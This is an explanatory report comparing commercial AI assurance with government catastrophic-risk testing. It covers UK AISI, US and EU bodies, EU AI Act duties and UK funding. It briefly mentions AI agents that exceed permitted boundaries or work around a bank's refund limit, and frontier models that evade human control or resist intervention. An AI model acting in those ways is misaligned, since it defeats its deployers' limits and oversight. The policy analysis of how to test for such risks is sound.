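# Commercial AI assurance and catastrophic-risk work in national AI institutions

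## What are the two kinds of work, and who does them?

Governments do two kinds of technical work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). One is AI assurance, which means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the results to the people who buy, use or regulate it. The other is assessing catastrophic risks, which are risks of harm on a national or global scale, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. Different public bodies usually do the two jobs, with different staff and legal powers, even when both are concerned with the same software.

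A British bank might put a customer-service agent on its website to answer questions about overdrafts and mortgages, look up accounts and issue small refunds. It would pay an AI company for access to a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time) and build the agent around it. An official at the financial regulator would ask whether the agent gives the bank's customers correct, fair and lawful answers, while a tester at a government AI institute would ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon or could act beyond human control.

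### One agent, two examinations

The tester examines the trained model itself, while the regulator examines the system, which is the product around the model together with its data, tools, instructions and users. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), shows how the same fault can have different effects in the two. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact. The same tendency can lead a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy, or an agent with more freedom to issue the wrong refund. A high score on a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is therefore weak evidence that the bank's system is reliable, because the bank's own documents, its filters or a long conversation can introduce new failures.

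According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, much current testing of generative AI deals with the safety of the underlying models rather than the reliability of finished applications. The Singapore-based foundation ran a pilot to narrow that gap, matching 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

In the example, the AI company is the developer because it trained the model. The bank is the deployer because it puts a system built on the model into use. The distinction matters when something needs repair, because the bank can quickly correct a wrong fee in the agent's documents but cannot retrain the model.

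Both officials rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model or system can do, tends to do, or does in use, but they set them up in almost opposite ways. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access a system as its users do, with every filter and tool in place. A tester of catastrophic risk often wants some of those safeguards removed. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Department staff will work in classified environments and study models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

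The regulator mostly wants to know rates, such as how often the agent misstates an overdraft fee and whether it does so more often for customers who write in poor English. The tester wants to know the most the model can do. If the model once produces a usable plan for a chemical weapon, it is dangerous even if it failed ninety-nine times before. A low score may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation.

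A bad answer harms the bank's customers, who have a contract with the bank and can complain, whereas a weapon harms people who may never have heard of the bank or the developer. After a poor result, the bank can correct the agent, narrow what it may do or take it down, and the regulator can act against a bank that refuses. Taking the agent off one website would not stop a model from helping people make weapons. The developer can delay the model's release or strengthen its safeguards, and ministers can take part in that decision if the law gives them a say.

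### Audits, certificates and accreditation

The term "assurance" came to AI from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). In assurance, measuring means gathering data on how a system works. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, often against a benchmark in a standard or in regulatory guidance. Communicating covers anything from an internal dashboard to a public certificate. The bank can do this work itself or hire an outside firm.

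An audit is an examination against stated criteria. A bias audit of the bank's agent would check its inputs and outputs for unfair differences between groups of customers. A compliance audit would check whether the bank follows its own policies and the law. Conformity assessment is the general term for checking a product, process or organisation against a standard or legal requirement.

Such a check can lead to certification, in which a third party confirms in writing that the product, process or service meets the requirements, according to *What are the differences between accreditation and certification* by the British Standards Institution (BSI), Britain's national standards body. Accreditation formally confirms that the certifier is itself competent and impartial. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) says in *Accreditation vs Certification* that its role is to "check the checkers". It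 accredits an organisation only for named activities. A laboratory accredited to find COVID-19 antigens in saliva swabs is not automatically accredited for other samples or antigens. The bank's customers would need to read an AI certificate just as narrowly. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, would not show that the agent quotes the right overdraft fee.

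Most of this system is still being built for AI. The research behind DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study from Britain's technology ministry, counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, with financial services among the specialist firms' key customers. It found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance. Ministers judged ten months later, in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), that the market was too immature to gain much from accrediting assurance firms. They chose to begin with a code of ethics and a skills framework for the people who do the work. Some certificates of individual competence existed by then, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them, so a bank buying an audit of its AI agent would have had no easy way to tell whether the auditor was competent.

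### Where catastrophe begins

Legislators have drawn the line for catastrophe in very different places. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. California's legislators set a far lower bar in Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier developers; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, carries the text. Their threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. One airliner crash can pass the first figure. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of these things:

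- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Readers of policy documents could misread the word "deploy" in the same law. It means making a frontier model available to a third party, so the company that deploys is the developer, not the bank.

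Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Congress used a narrower definition that covers only extinction. The boundary between catastrophic and existential risk matters less to testers than to philosophers, because testing whether a model can help build a pathogen is much the same whether the feared outbreak would kill thousands of people or everyone.

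Some harms concern both reliability work and catastrophic-risk work. Singapore AISI lists an agent that exceeds its permitted boundaries among the ordinary failures of deployed systems. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, treats a model's ability to adapt to human attempts to intervene as a loss-of-control issue. An agent that works around a bank's refund limit could be an early, low-stakes instance of loss of control or the result of a badly written instruction, and it takes an investigation to find out which.

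The two kinds of work also overlap in finance. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, is most concerned about agents that initiate transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale. If a criminal tricks a bank's agent into emptying one account, that is a matter for the bank, the customer and the FCA. If criminals exploited the same weakness in the same model at forty banks in one afternoon, the losses could approach California's billion-dollar threshold for catastrophic risk.

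The UK government treats the two kinds of work as overlapping. It counts the testing of frontier models as a form of assurance, and DSIT asked its institute to study biased outputs and discrimination as well as weapons and loss of control.

### The public bodies and their powers

Measurement laboratories develop measurement methods that others can repeat. Britain has the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), and the United States has the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. Neither can order a bank to do anything. Standards bodies such as BSI turn agreed methods into published standards, which a firm must follow only when a law or contract requires it. Standards are still important to the regulator's side of the example. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Without an agreed test, two auditors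 can examine the same agent and reach results that nobody can compare.

An accreditation body has power over the checkers but not over the bank. Britain has only one, UKAS, which the government appointed under the Accreditation Regulations 2009, according to the UK government's *Conformity assessment and accreditation*.

Consumer and sector regulators can compel firms to act. The FCA authorises firms, supervises them and takes enforcement action, and it has begun to apply those powers to AI agents. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu reported that some agent products may need authorisation at launch and that others may come to need it as they change. The FCA also learns from the firms it oversees. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervisory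 work and from schemes such as AI Live Testing.

AI safety or security institutes normally have expertise but no power to compel. DSIT stated at the start that the British institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute was renamed the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart, which has had two earlier names, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. Developers give it access to their models by voluntary agreement. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

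The European Union's AI Office is an exception because it both evaluates models and enforces legislation. Singapore has tended to favour persuasion. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* as a set of voluntary guidelines.

| Place | Body | Main work on AI | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | NPL | Measurement methods | None |
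| Britain | BSI | Standards, audits, certification | Only over its own certificates |
| Britain | UKAS | Accreditation of certifiers and laboratories | Grants or refuses accreditation |
| Britain | FCA | Financial firms' use of AI | Authorisation, supervision, enforcement |
| Britain | UK AISI | Evaluation of frontier models, safety research | None |
| US | NIST | Measurement, voluntary guidance | None |
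| US | CAISSI | Tests of frontier models for national-security risks | None of its own |
| EU | AI Office | Rules for and evaluation of general-purpose models | Legal enforcement |
| EU | Market surveillance authorities in member states | Checks on AI systems on the market | Legal enforcement |
| Singapore | IMDA | Guidance on testing applications | AI testing guidelines are voluntary |
| Singapore | Singapore AISI | Research, evaluation methods | None |

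### The AI safety institutes and their network

Most of the bodies in the table are far older than the technology, but the institutes are recent. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to study the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. DSIT gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

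Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, grouped these three together as technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. In practice they were less alike. By the autumn of 2024 only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and the Japanese one had said that it would do no research and development of its own. Araujo and colleagues also reported that some analysts complained that the institutes specialised too much and might neglect fairness and bias, which the regulator asks about in the bank example.

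The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to share research on the risks of advanced AI, develop common testing practices, run joint exercises, seek shared ways of interpreting the results, and bring in countries at all levels of development. The network has no authority over its members or any company.

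In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator and the same ten members. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. It gave no separate explanation for dropping the word "safety".

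The network's later work fits the new name. In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, whom members consider crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers the choice of benchmarks, the comparability of results, elicitation and record-keeping. Much of that would be as useful to the bank's auditor as to a tester checking whether a model helps with weapons. In separate papers, the Canadian institute argued for being open about methods but withholding sensitive material, such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons, and the French institute advised evaluators short of time and money to first identify the decision their results will inform. Members plan to pay particular attention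 to AI agents in their next round of guidance.

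## Why do governments usually separate the two jobs?

Some reasons for separating AI assurance from catastrophic-risk work come from the work itself and would apply in any country. Others depend on which offices already existed when the technology arrived, or on arguments that ministers preferred to avoid. Britain is a useful case for distinguishing the two kinds of reason. In three years, its ministers set up an institute that covered both bias and weapons, removed bias from its remit, and then abolished the department that had been responsible for both jobs.

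### Laws older than the technology

Most of the bodies that now check AI products were already checking other things. The FCA supervised banks years before any bank had an AI agent, and a misleading answer about a loan can break the same rules whether a clerk or a model gives it. In a March 2023 white paper, the British government decided against creating a new AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, in their own sectors.

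No regulator had comparable powers over a model that might help someone grow a pathogen. Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The catastrophic-risk work therefore went to a new body with no statutory basis.

Inherited law explains the split better than it justifies it, because such law is mostly an accident of history and can be extended to new risks. In October 2026 the government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as hospitals and utilities. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the changes would help protect those services from AI-related risks, including autonomous systems that evade human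 oversight. If Parliament agrees, an ordinary law about essential services will cover part of the risk that ministers once assigned to a special institute.

### A product in use, a model before release

An unreleased model is not yet in use at a bank or any other business, and it has no customers or record of complaints. Its testers depend on a handful of developers for early access. DSIT (2026) reported in its last annual accounts that UK AISI had secured access agreements with the major developers and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

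An auditor of a finished product deals with the deployer and needs different things. The UK government listed them in its 2025 roadmap for the assurance market:

- the limits of what the system is for;
- its inputs and outputs;
- the algorithm and its parameters;
- the arrangements for monitoring and changing it;
- the papers that describe how the firm manages it.

Some audits need all of this, while others need only the paperwork. The UK government used this difference to explain how it divides the work. UK AISI deals with security risks from advanced AI and the evaluations that developers carry out, while assurance covers everyone from the developer to the final user.

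That is a substantive reason to have two kinds of test and two sets of access agreements, but a weaker reason to have two institutions, since one laboratory can be accredited for several unrelated activities. AI agents also blur the distinction. An agent's capabilities depend heavily on the tools and permissions its deployer gives it, so a serious loss of control might begin in a product that a company bought through its ordinary purchasing process. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's technical authority on cyber security, are already working on how to respond to incidents involving agents.

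### Who would pay for the test

A bank has its own reasons to buy an audit, because a bad AI agent brings it complaints, fines and lost customers. Investors also now ask for assurance evidence before they invest, insurers consider it when they decide on coverage, and buyers have begun to write AI governance into contracts, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an article by the British technology trade association techUK.

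The strongest reason for treating the two jobs differently is that companies left to themselves will buy too little testing for catastrophic risks such as a pandemic, so taxpayers have to fund it. Unlike the bank, a company that paid for very thorough testing of this kind would bear the whole cost and receive a tiny share of the benefit. The developer also could not compensate all the victims of a pandemic.

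Not all assurance belongs on the private side, though. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool did not buy the tool and may never learn that it exists. The employer chooses and pays the auditor. People harmed by bias are in some ways more like the victims of a pandemic than like the bank's customers, because they too are outside the contract. Work on bias needs public money for much the same reason.

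### Secrets and specialists

Assurance providers have to share their results, because customers cannot rely on a certificate nobody may read, but a finding about nerve agents should reach as few people as possible. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament from the then technology secretary, named UK AISI's partners as the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community. Staff who work with such partners need security clearance and secure premises, which a firm that audits hiring software does not need.

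Secrecy is a substantial reason to separate some staff and data from the rest, but a single institution can do that internally. Assurance also involves secrets. Companies hesitate to show auditors their training data, and some fear that sharing too much would expose their systems to attack. The UK government suggests a remedy that came from catastrophic-risk work. UK AISI, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where an outsider can examine a system without taking its contents. Commercial auditors could use them too.

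It is less clear what the shortage of specialists implies for separating the two jobs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has just over 100 technical staff, whom it recruited on lower salaries than the private sector pays. Assurance firms, especially small ones, told the government that they struggle to find and keep qualified people. The two jobs require skills that only partly overlap. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that AI auditors must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance, and need knowledge of regulation, ethics and the sector in question. A chemist who understands nerve agents may have none of these skills, and few bank auditors could judge a protocol for growing a virus.

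Both jobs need engineers who can build and run evaluations, however, and separate institutions have to compete for them. The shortage of these engineers is at least as good a reason to pool them as to divide them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri seem to see merit in both arguments. They ask UK AISI to take on a large new role in assurance, but in the same article they warn it against overstretching its technical staff.

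### Assurance as an industry

British ministers regard assurance as a commercial product. The UK government estimates that the sector employs 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, measured as gross value added. It projects more than £18.8 billion in 2035 if barriers to the wider use of AI come down. That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, so the figure is better read as an ambition than as a forecast. The Commons committee also sees assurance as a promising export.

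Growth policy explains why assurance has its own market programme, but not why catastrophic-risk work went elsewhere. There is a reasonable argument that growth policy should keep the two apart. Officials whose task is to make an industry grow have some reason to prefer light tests and good news, so a body that may have to report that a model is dangerous should not answer to them. Britain did not act on that argument. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described UK AISI in June 2025 as a directorate of DSIT, the department that also ran assurance policy and the government's plan for AI growth. Kyle presented the institute as a condition of growth, on the grounds that the country could not enjoy the benefits of AI without dealing with its risks.

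Politics explains more, and its effect is easiest to follow in the order in which things happened.

### From an ethics centre to a safety institute

Britain started with ethics, setting up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) inside the culture department in 2018 to advise on data-driven technology and AI. One of the CDEI's first large projects was a review of bias in algorithmic decisions, published in 2020, which covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. In 2021, about two years before the safety institute existed, the CDEI published the country's first roadmap for an AI assurance market.

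The centre moved to DSIT when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the department in February 2023. Ministers disbanded the centre's advisory board later that year, and in February 2024 they renamed the remaining team the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from its name. By then it had become an ordinary part of the department.

In 2023 the British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce to work on catastrophic risk, with an initial £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, came from outside the civil service and reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. Ministers created the taskforce rather than enlarging the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation because they wanted speed, people from the leading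 laboratories and a link to the intelligence agencies. The centre, an advisory body, could offer little of any of these.

The taskforce's remit widened when it became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute's founding paper listed four areas for evaluation: capabilities with both civilian and military uses, effects on society (including bias), the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. For the next fifteen months, the two jobs overlapped in Britain more than they were separated, because the institute's formal remit ranged from discrimination to extinction while a different team in the same department handled assurance.

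### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science, innovation and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He said his department would address those through other work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge (a grant competition for ways to find and correct bias) and the programme on AI assurance.

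The institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept working on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and loss of control over AI. It also gained a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home office, the interior ministry. At the end of the letter, Kyle added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain should not ignore this.

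None of the reasons considered so far explains why the line falls there. Fraud mostly harms individuals, many of whom can complain to a bank, and a single case is nowhere near a catastrophe. Bias in a widely used model could affect far more people. But almost nobody in Parliament disagrees about the subjects the institute kept. No party defends fraud or bioweapons, whereas parties do disagree about when a chatbot's answer is biased and when correcting it becomes censorship. Kyle came close to saying so when he told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The timing also fits, since President Trump had made ideological bias in AI a political issue in the United States a few weeks earlier. Kyle did not say he wanted to avoid this disagreement, but it is a fairly safe inference.

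Critics objected at once. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute on data and AI, argued that the narrower approach would neglect a range of harms to people and society that the government had promised to tackle through the institute. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said the change was another downgrade of ethics in AI development and argued that public trust requires transparency as much as security. The government replied that the institute's work would not change. Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team "have always focussed on".

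The reply is plausible as a description of where most of the staff had spent their time, and UK AISI has continued to study some social harms. But it is wrong about the remit, because the founding paper explicitly included bias.

The promise that other programmes would look after bias has held up less well, and on this point Birtwistle had the stronger argument. According to the UK government, the Fairness Innovation Challenge awarded a little over £500,000 to four teams, which worked on healthcare, recruitment, financial services and higher education. It ended in March 2025, within five weeks of the letter that had said it would take on the work on bias. The teams' tools are still public, but only the assurance programme was left of the two programmes Kyle had named.

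Governments have a practical reason as well as a political one for separating the two jobs. An institute that depends on voluntary access to AI models and on the goodwill of successive ministers could lose both in a dispute about speech, and its work on pathogens would suffer too. Separation protects that work, but it leaves the disputed subject to an office with less money and fewer defenders.

### What the assurance programme does

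The remaining programme took its present shape in September 2025, when DSIT published its roadmap. Besides the 524 firms in the market, the UK government gives a figure of 161 UK-based assurance firms, so the size of the domestic industry depends on which figure is used. DSIT's larger concern in the roadmap is the quality of assurance, and it considered three ways to improve it: certifying the people who do the work, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them.

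Process certification would give a quality mark to a particular method, such as a way of auditing for bias. DSIT looked at cyber security, where certifying a product under the international Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average and cost so much that many firms stayed out. AI testing methods change faster than that. DSIT also worried that a certificate might suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't. To accredit firms, accreditors need standards to work from, and few yet exist for AI assurance. UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems, but that covers only a small part of the field.

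DSIT chose to start with the people who do AI assurance, citing the example of the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards of competence for the cyber security profession and its specialisms. This is sensible for a young market, but a professional qualification shows a bank only that its auditor has studied the subject and accepted a code of conduct, not that the auditor's test measures anything useful. The UK government cites research by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, which suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

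The roadmap did not include certification of AI products, so even if everything in it succeeds, customers will have no official mark showing that the bank's agent is acceptable. This keeps assurance voluntary and means the government does not have to vouch for any product. It leaves the private market, with some government encouragement, to do most of the work assigned to "AI assurance" in Kyle's letter.

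The consortium that DSIT promised in the roadmap started nine months later, in June 2026. Its chair is BCS, the professional body for computing, which had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and so was not neutral on whether to have one. techUK leads an advisory group for the companies that build, buy and use AI. In its first year the consortium is due to produce the code of ethics and the skills framework, and to map the information that assurance firms need from their clients. A certification scheme for individuals could follow, probably starting with AI auditors.

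The Centre for AI Measurement, which NPL runs, works on better metrics. DSIT gave NPL the contract without a competition, saying that no reasonable alternative supplier existed. DSIT's notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), sets four tasks: to help create new testing tools faster, to research good practice and performance measures, to help industry develop and validate assurance products, and to share knowledge within the sector and with international partners. NPL expects the centre to bring assurance tools to market faster and to support both economic growth and national security.

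The second task has a "focus on highly capable AI systems", and DSIT's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund has a similar purpose. So the assurance side spends part of its small research budget on the kind of model that UK AISI tests. UK AISI's role in the measurement work is probably advisory. Although techUK names NPL and UK AISI as joint anchors of that work, the contract notice lists NPL as the only supplier, and NPL's launch announcement does not mention the institute.

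### The money on each side

The sums differ by more than a factor of ten. DSIT planned the institute's budget up to 2030, and the Treasury has since added to it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

| Programme | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Over £500,000 | Ended March 2025 |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | First round due in spring 2026 |
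| NPL's Centre for AI Measurement | £10.5 million before tax | April 2026 to March 2030 |
| UK AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 |
| UK AISI | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| UK AISI, additional | £120 million | Announced October 2026 |

Over the same four years, UK AISI was to receive about 23 times as much as the measurement centre, not counting the extra £120 million. Adding the contract and the innovation fund together could count the same money twice, because NPL calls its centre a cornerstone of the fund. If the fund pays for the contract, little will be left for anyone else. DSIT also gave £558 million for those four years to the National Measurement System, the programme behind Britain's measurement laboratories. That is more than twice the institute's planned budget, but AI is a small part of the measurement work it supports, so the total is not a useful comparison.

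Most of the gap follows from who pays. Banks and hospitals buy assurance audits, so the state can reasonably limit itself to standards, skills and measurement science. Catastrophic-risk testing has hardly any customers besides the state. This argument fails for bias, because the people who suffer from it are not the people who buy the audits. The only dedicated public money for bias in the table was half a million pounds, and that programme has closed.

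### After the technology department

Until the summer of 2026, Britain kept the two jobs in separate teams within one department, DSIT. Then Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished DSIT in his first week. Responsibility for AI strategy, public sector use of AI and UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The business department took AI growth, investment and infrastructure. The culture department took cyber security (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026).

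The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the changes does not mention AI assurance. Koopman reported that, nearly two months after the announcement, ministers admitted that a small number of policy areas still had no department and that some staff did not know where they would work. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) thought AI policy was the most fragmented part of the reorganisation and warned that Burnham might have spread it too thinly for anyone to grasp. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still links the parts of AI policy by serving in both the prime minister's office and the business department.

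The ministers justified their decision by saying that technology belongs in every part of the economy and should not have its own department. As a side effect, Britain's institute for catastrophic risk became independent of the department that promotes AI, although nobody had argued that it should be.

UK AISI's work has been moving back towards assurance. The Treasury expects it to use its new money to develop technical standards. On 30 November 2026 Burnham offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation of their models, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). An assurance system consists of standards and independent evaluation, though here they concern frontier models.

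Cavanaugh and Camilleri go much further. They propose that UK AISI set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure, that UKAS check the firms against them, and that government departments buy from the list of firms that pass. They concede that this would exceed the institute's remit and need a deliberate political decision.

UK AISI still has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Dropping bias from the institute's remit did not prevent this, because the pressure came through its dependence on foreign companies and their government.

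The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, and any power to stop a release. The committee formally oversees the business department, but the institute it wants to strengthen now belongs to the Cabinet Office.

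## How do the EU and other countries divide the work?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has the powers that the British committee wants for UK AISI. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a frontier model, fine its developer and, in extreme cases, take the model off the market. These powers come from the AI Act of 2024, which also governs ordinary products such as software that sorts job applications. The EU deals with both kinds of work in one law, but with different duties, deadlines and officials for each. South Korea has a similarly structured law. Most other countries with a safety institute have given it no power over companies, and rely on older regulators or on persuasion.

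### High-risk systems in the EU

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers that supply the EU market, wherever they are based. If the bank in the earlier example were in Frankfurt, it would be the deployer of its AI agent, and probably also the provider because it built the agent itself.

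The heaviest duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include scoring exams, sorting CVs, rating people's credit and assisting in surgery. An agent that only answers questions about overdrafts would normally fall outside this category, though it must tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. If the bank let the agent decide who is creditworthy, the system would become high-risk, and the bank would have to take these steps:

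1. It manages the system's risks, checks the training data for bias, writes technical documentation, keeps logs, provides for human oversight, and makes the system accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.
2. To find out what "enough" means, it can follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Authorities then presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.
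3. It carries out a conformity assessment.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.
5. It monitors the system in use and reports serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which can demand documents and order the bank to correct or withdraw the system.

The third step involves outside assessors less often than its name suggests. A notified body is a conformity assessment body that a national authority has designated to do this work. According to the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), biometric systems are currently the only standalone high-risk systems in which notified bodies have a role. For AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, the law on that product determines whether the manufacturer needs an outside assessor. The bank would assess its own credit-scoring agent, and the seller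 of a CV-sorting tool would assess that tool. No independent party has to examine either system until there is a complaint, an incident or an inspection.

Such a design depends heavily on good standards and active national authorities, and both are late. Only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, as 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported from a European Parliament briefing. Companies also lacked the standards that translate the law into everyday procedures, which Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives as a reason for postponing the rules. In July 2026 EU legislators did so through the Digital Omnibus, the regulation quoted above. The main dates are now these:

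| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for standalone high-risk systems |
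| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The delay will last much longer for some products. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules begin will come under them only if its design changes significantly. The seller of a CV-sorting tool launched in November 2027 could avoid the new duties for years by leaving the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

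The Commission's original 2021 proposal was about products, and legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Commission can now enforce those later rules, but the protections that gave the Act its original purpose, such as those for job applicants in the EU, will not apply for another year.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, manipulation that harms people, disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, and threats to fundamental rights. Because the list includes fundamental rights, systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk, and the EU's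 model evaluators keep some responsibility for discrimination, which British ministers took away from UK AISI.

Officials need a way to decide which models to worry about before anyone has tested them, and European Union legislators chose the amount of computation used in training. *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A developer can work out that number in advance and an official can check it, but it is a crude guide to danger because better training methods allow later models to do more with less computation. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as presenting systemic risks. The developer of a model above the threshold may try to show that it does not present such risks.

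Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The developer does the testing and pays for it, as the bank does for its credit-scoring system, but different people read the results.

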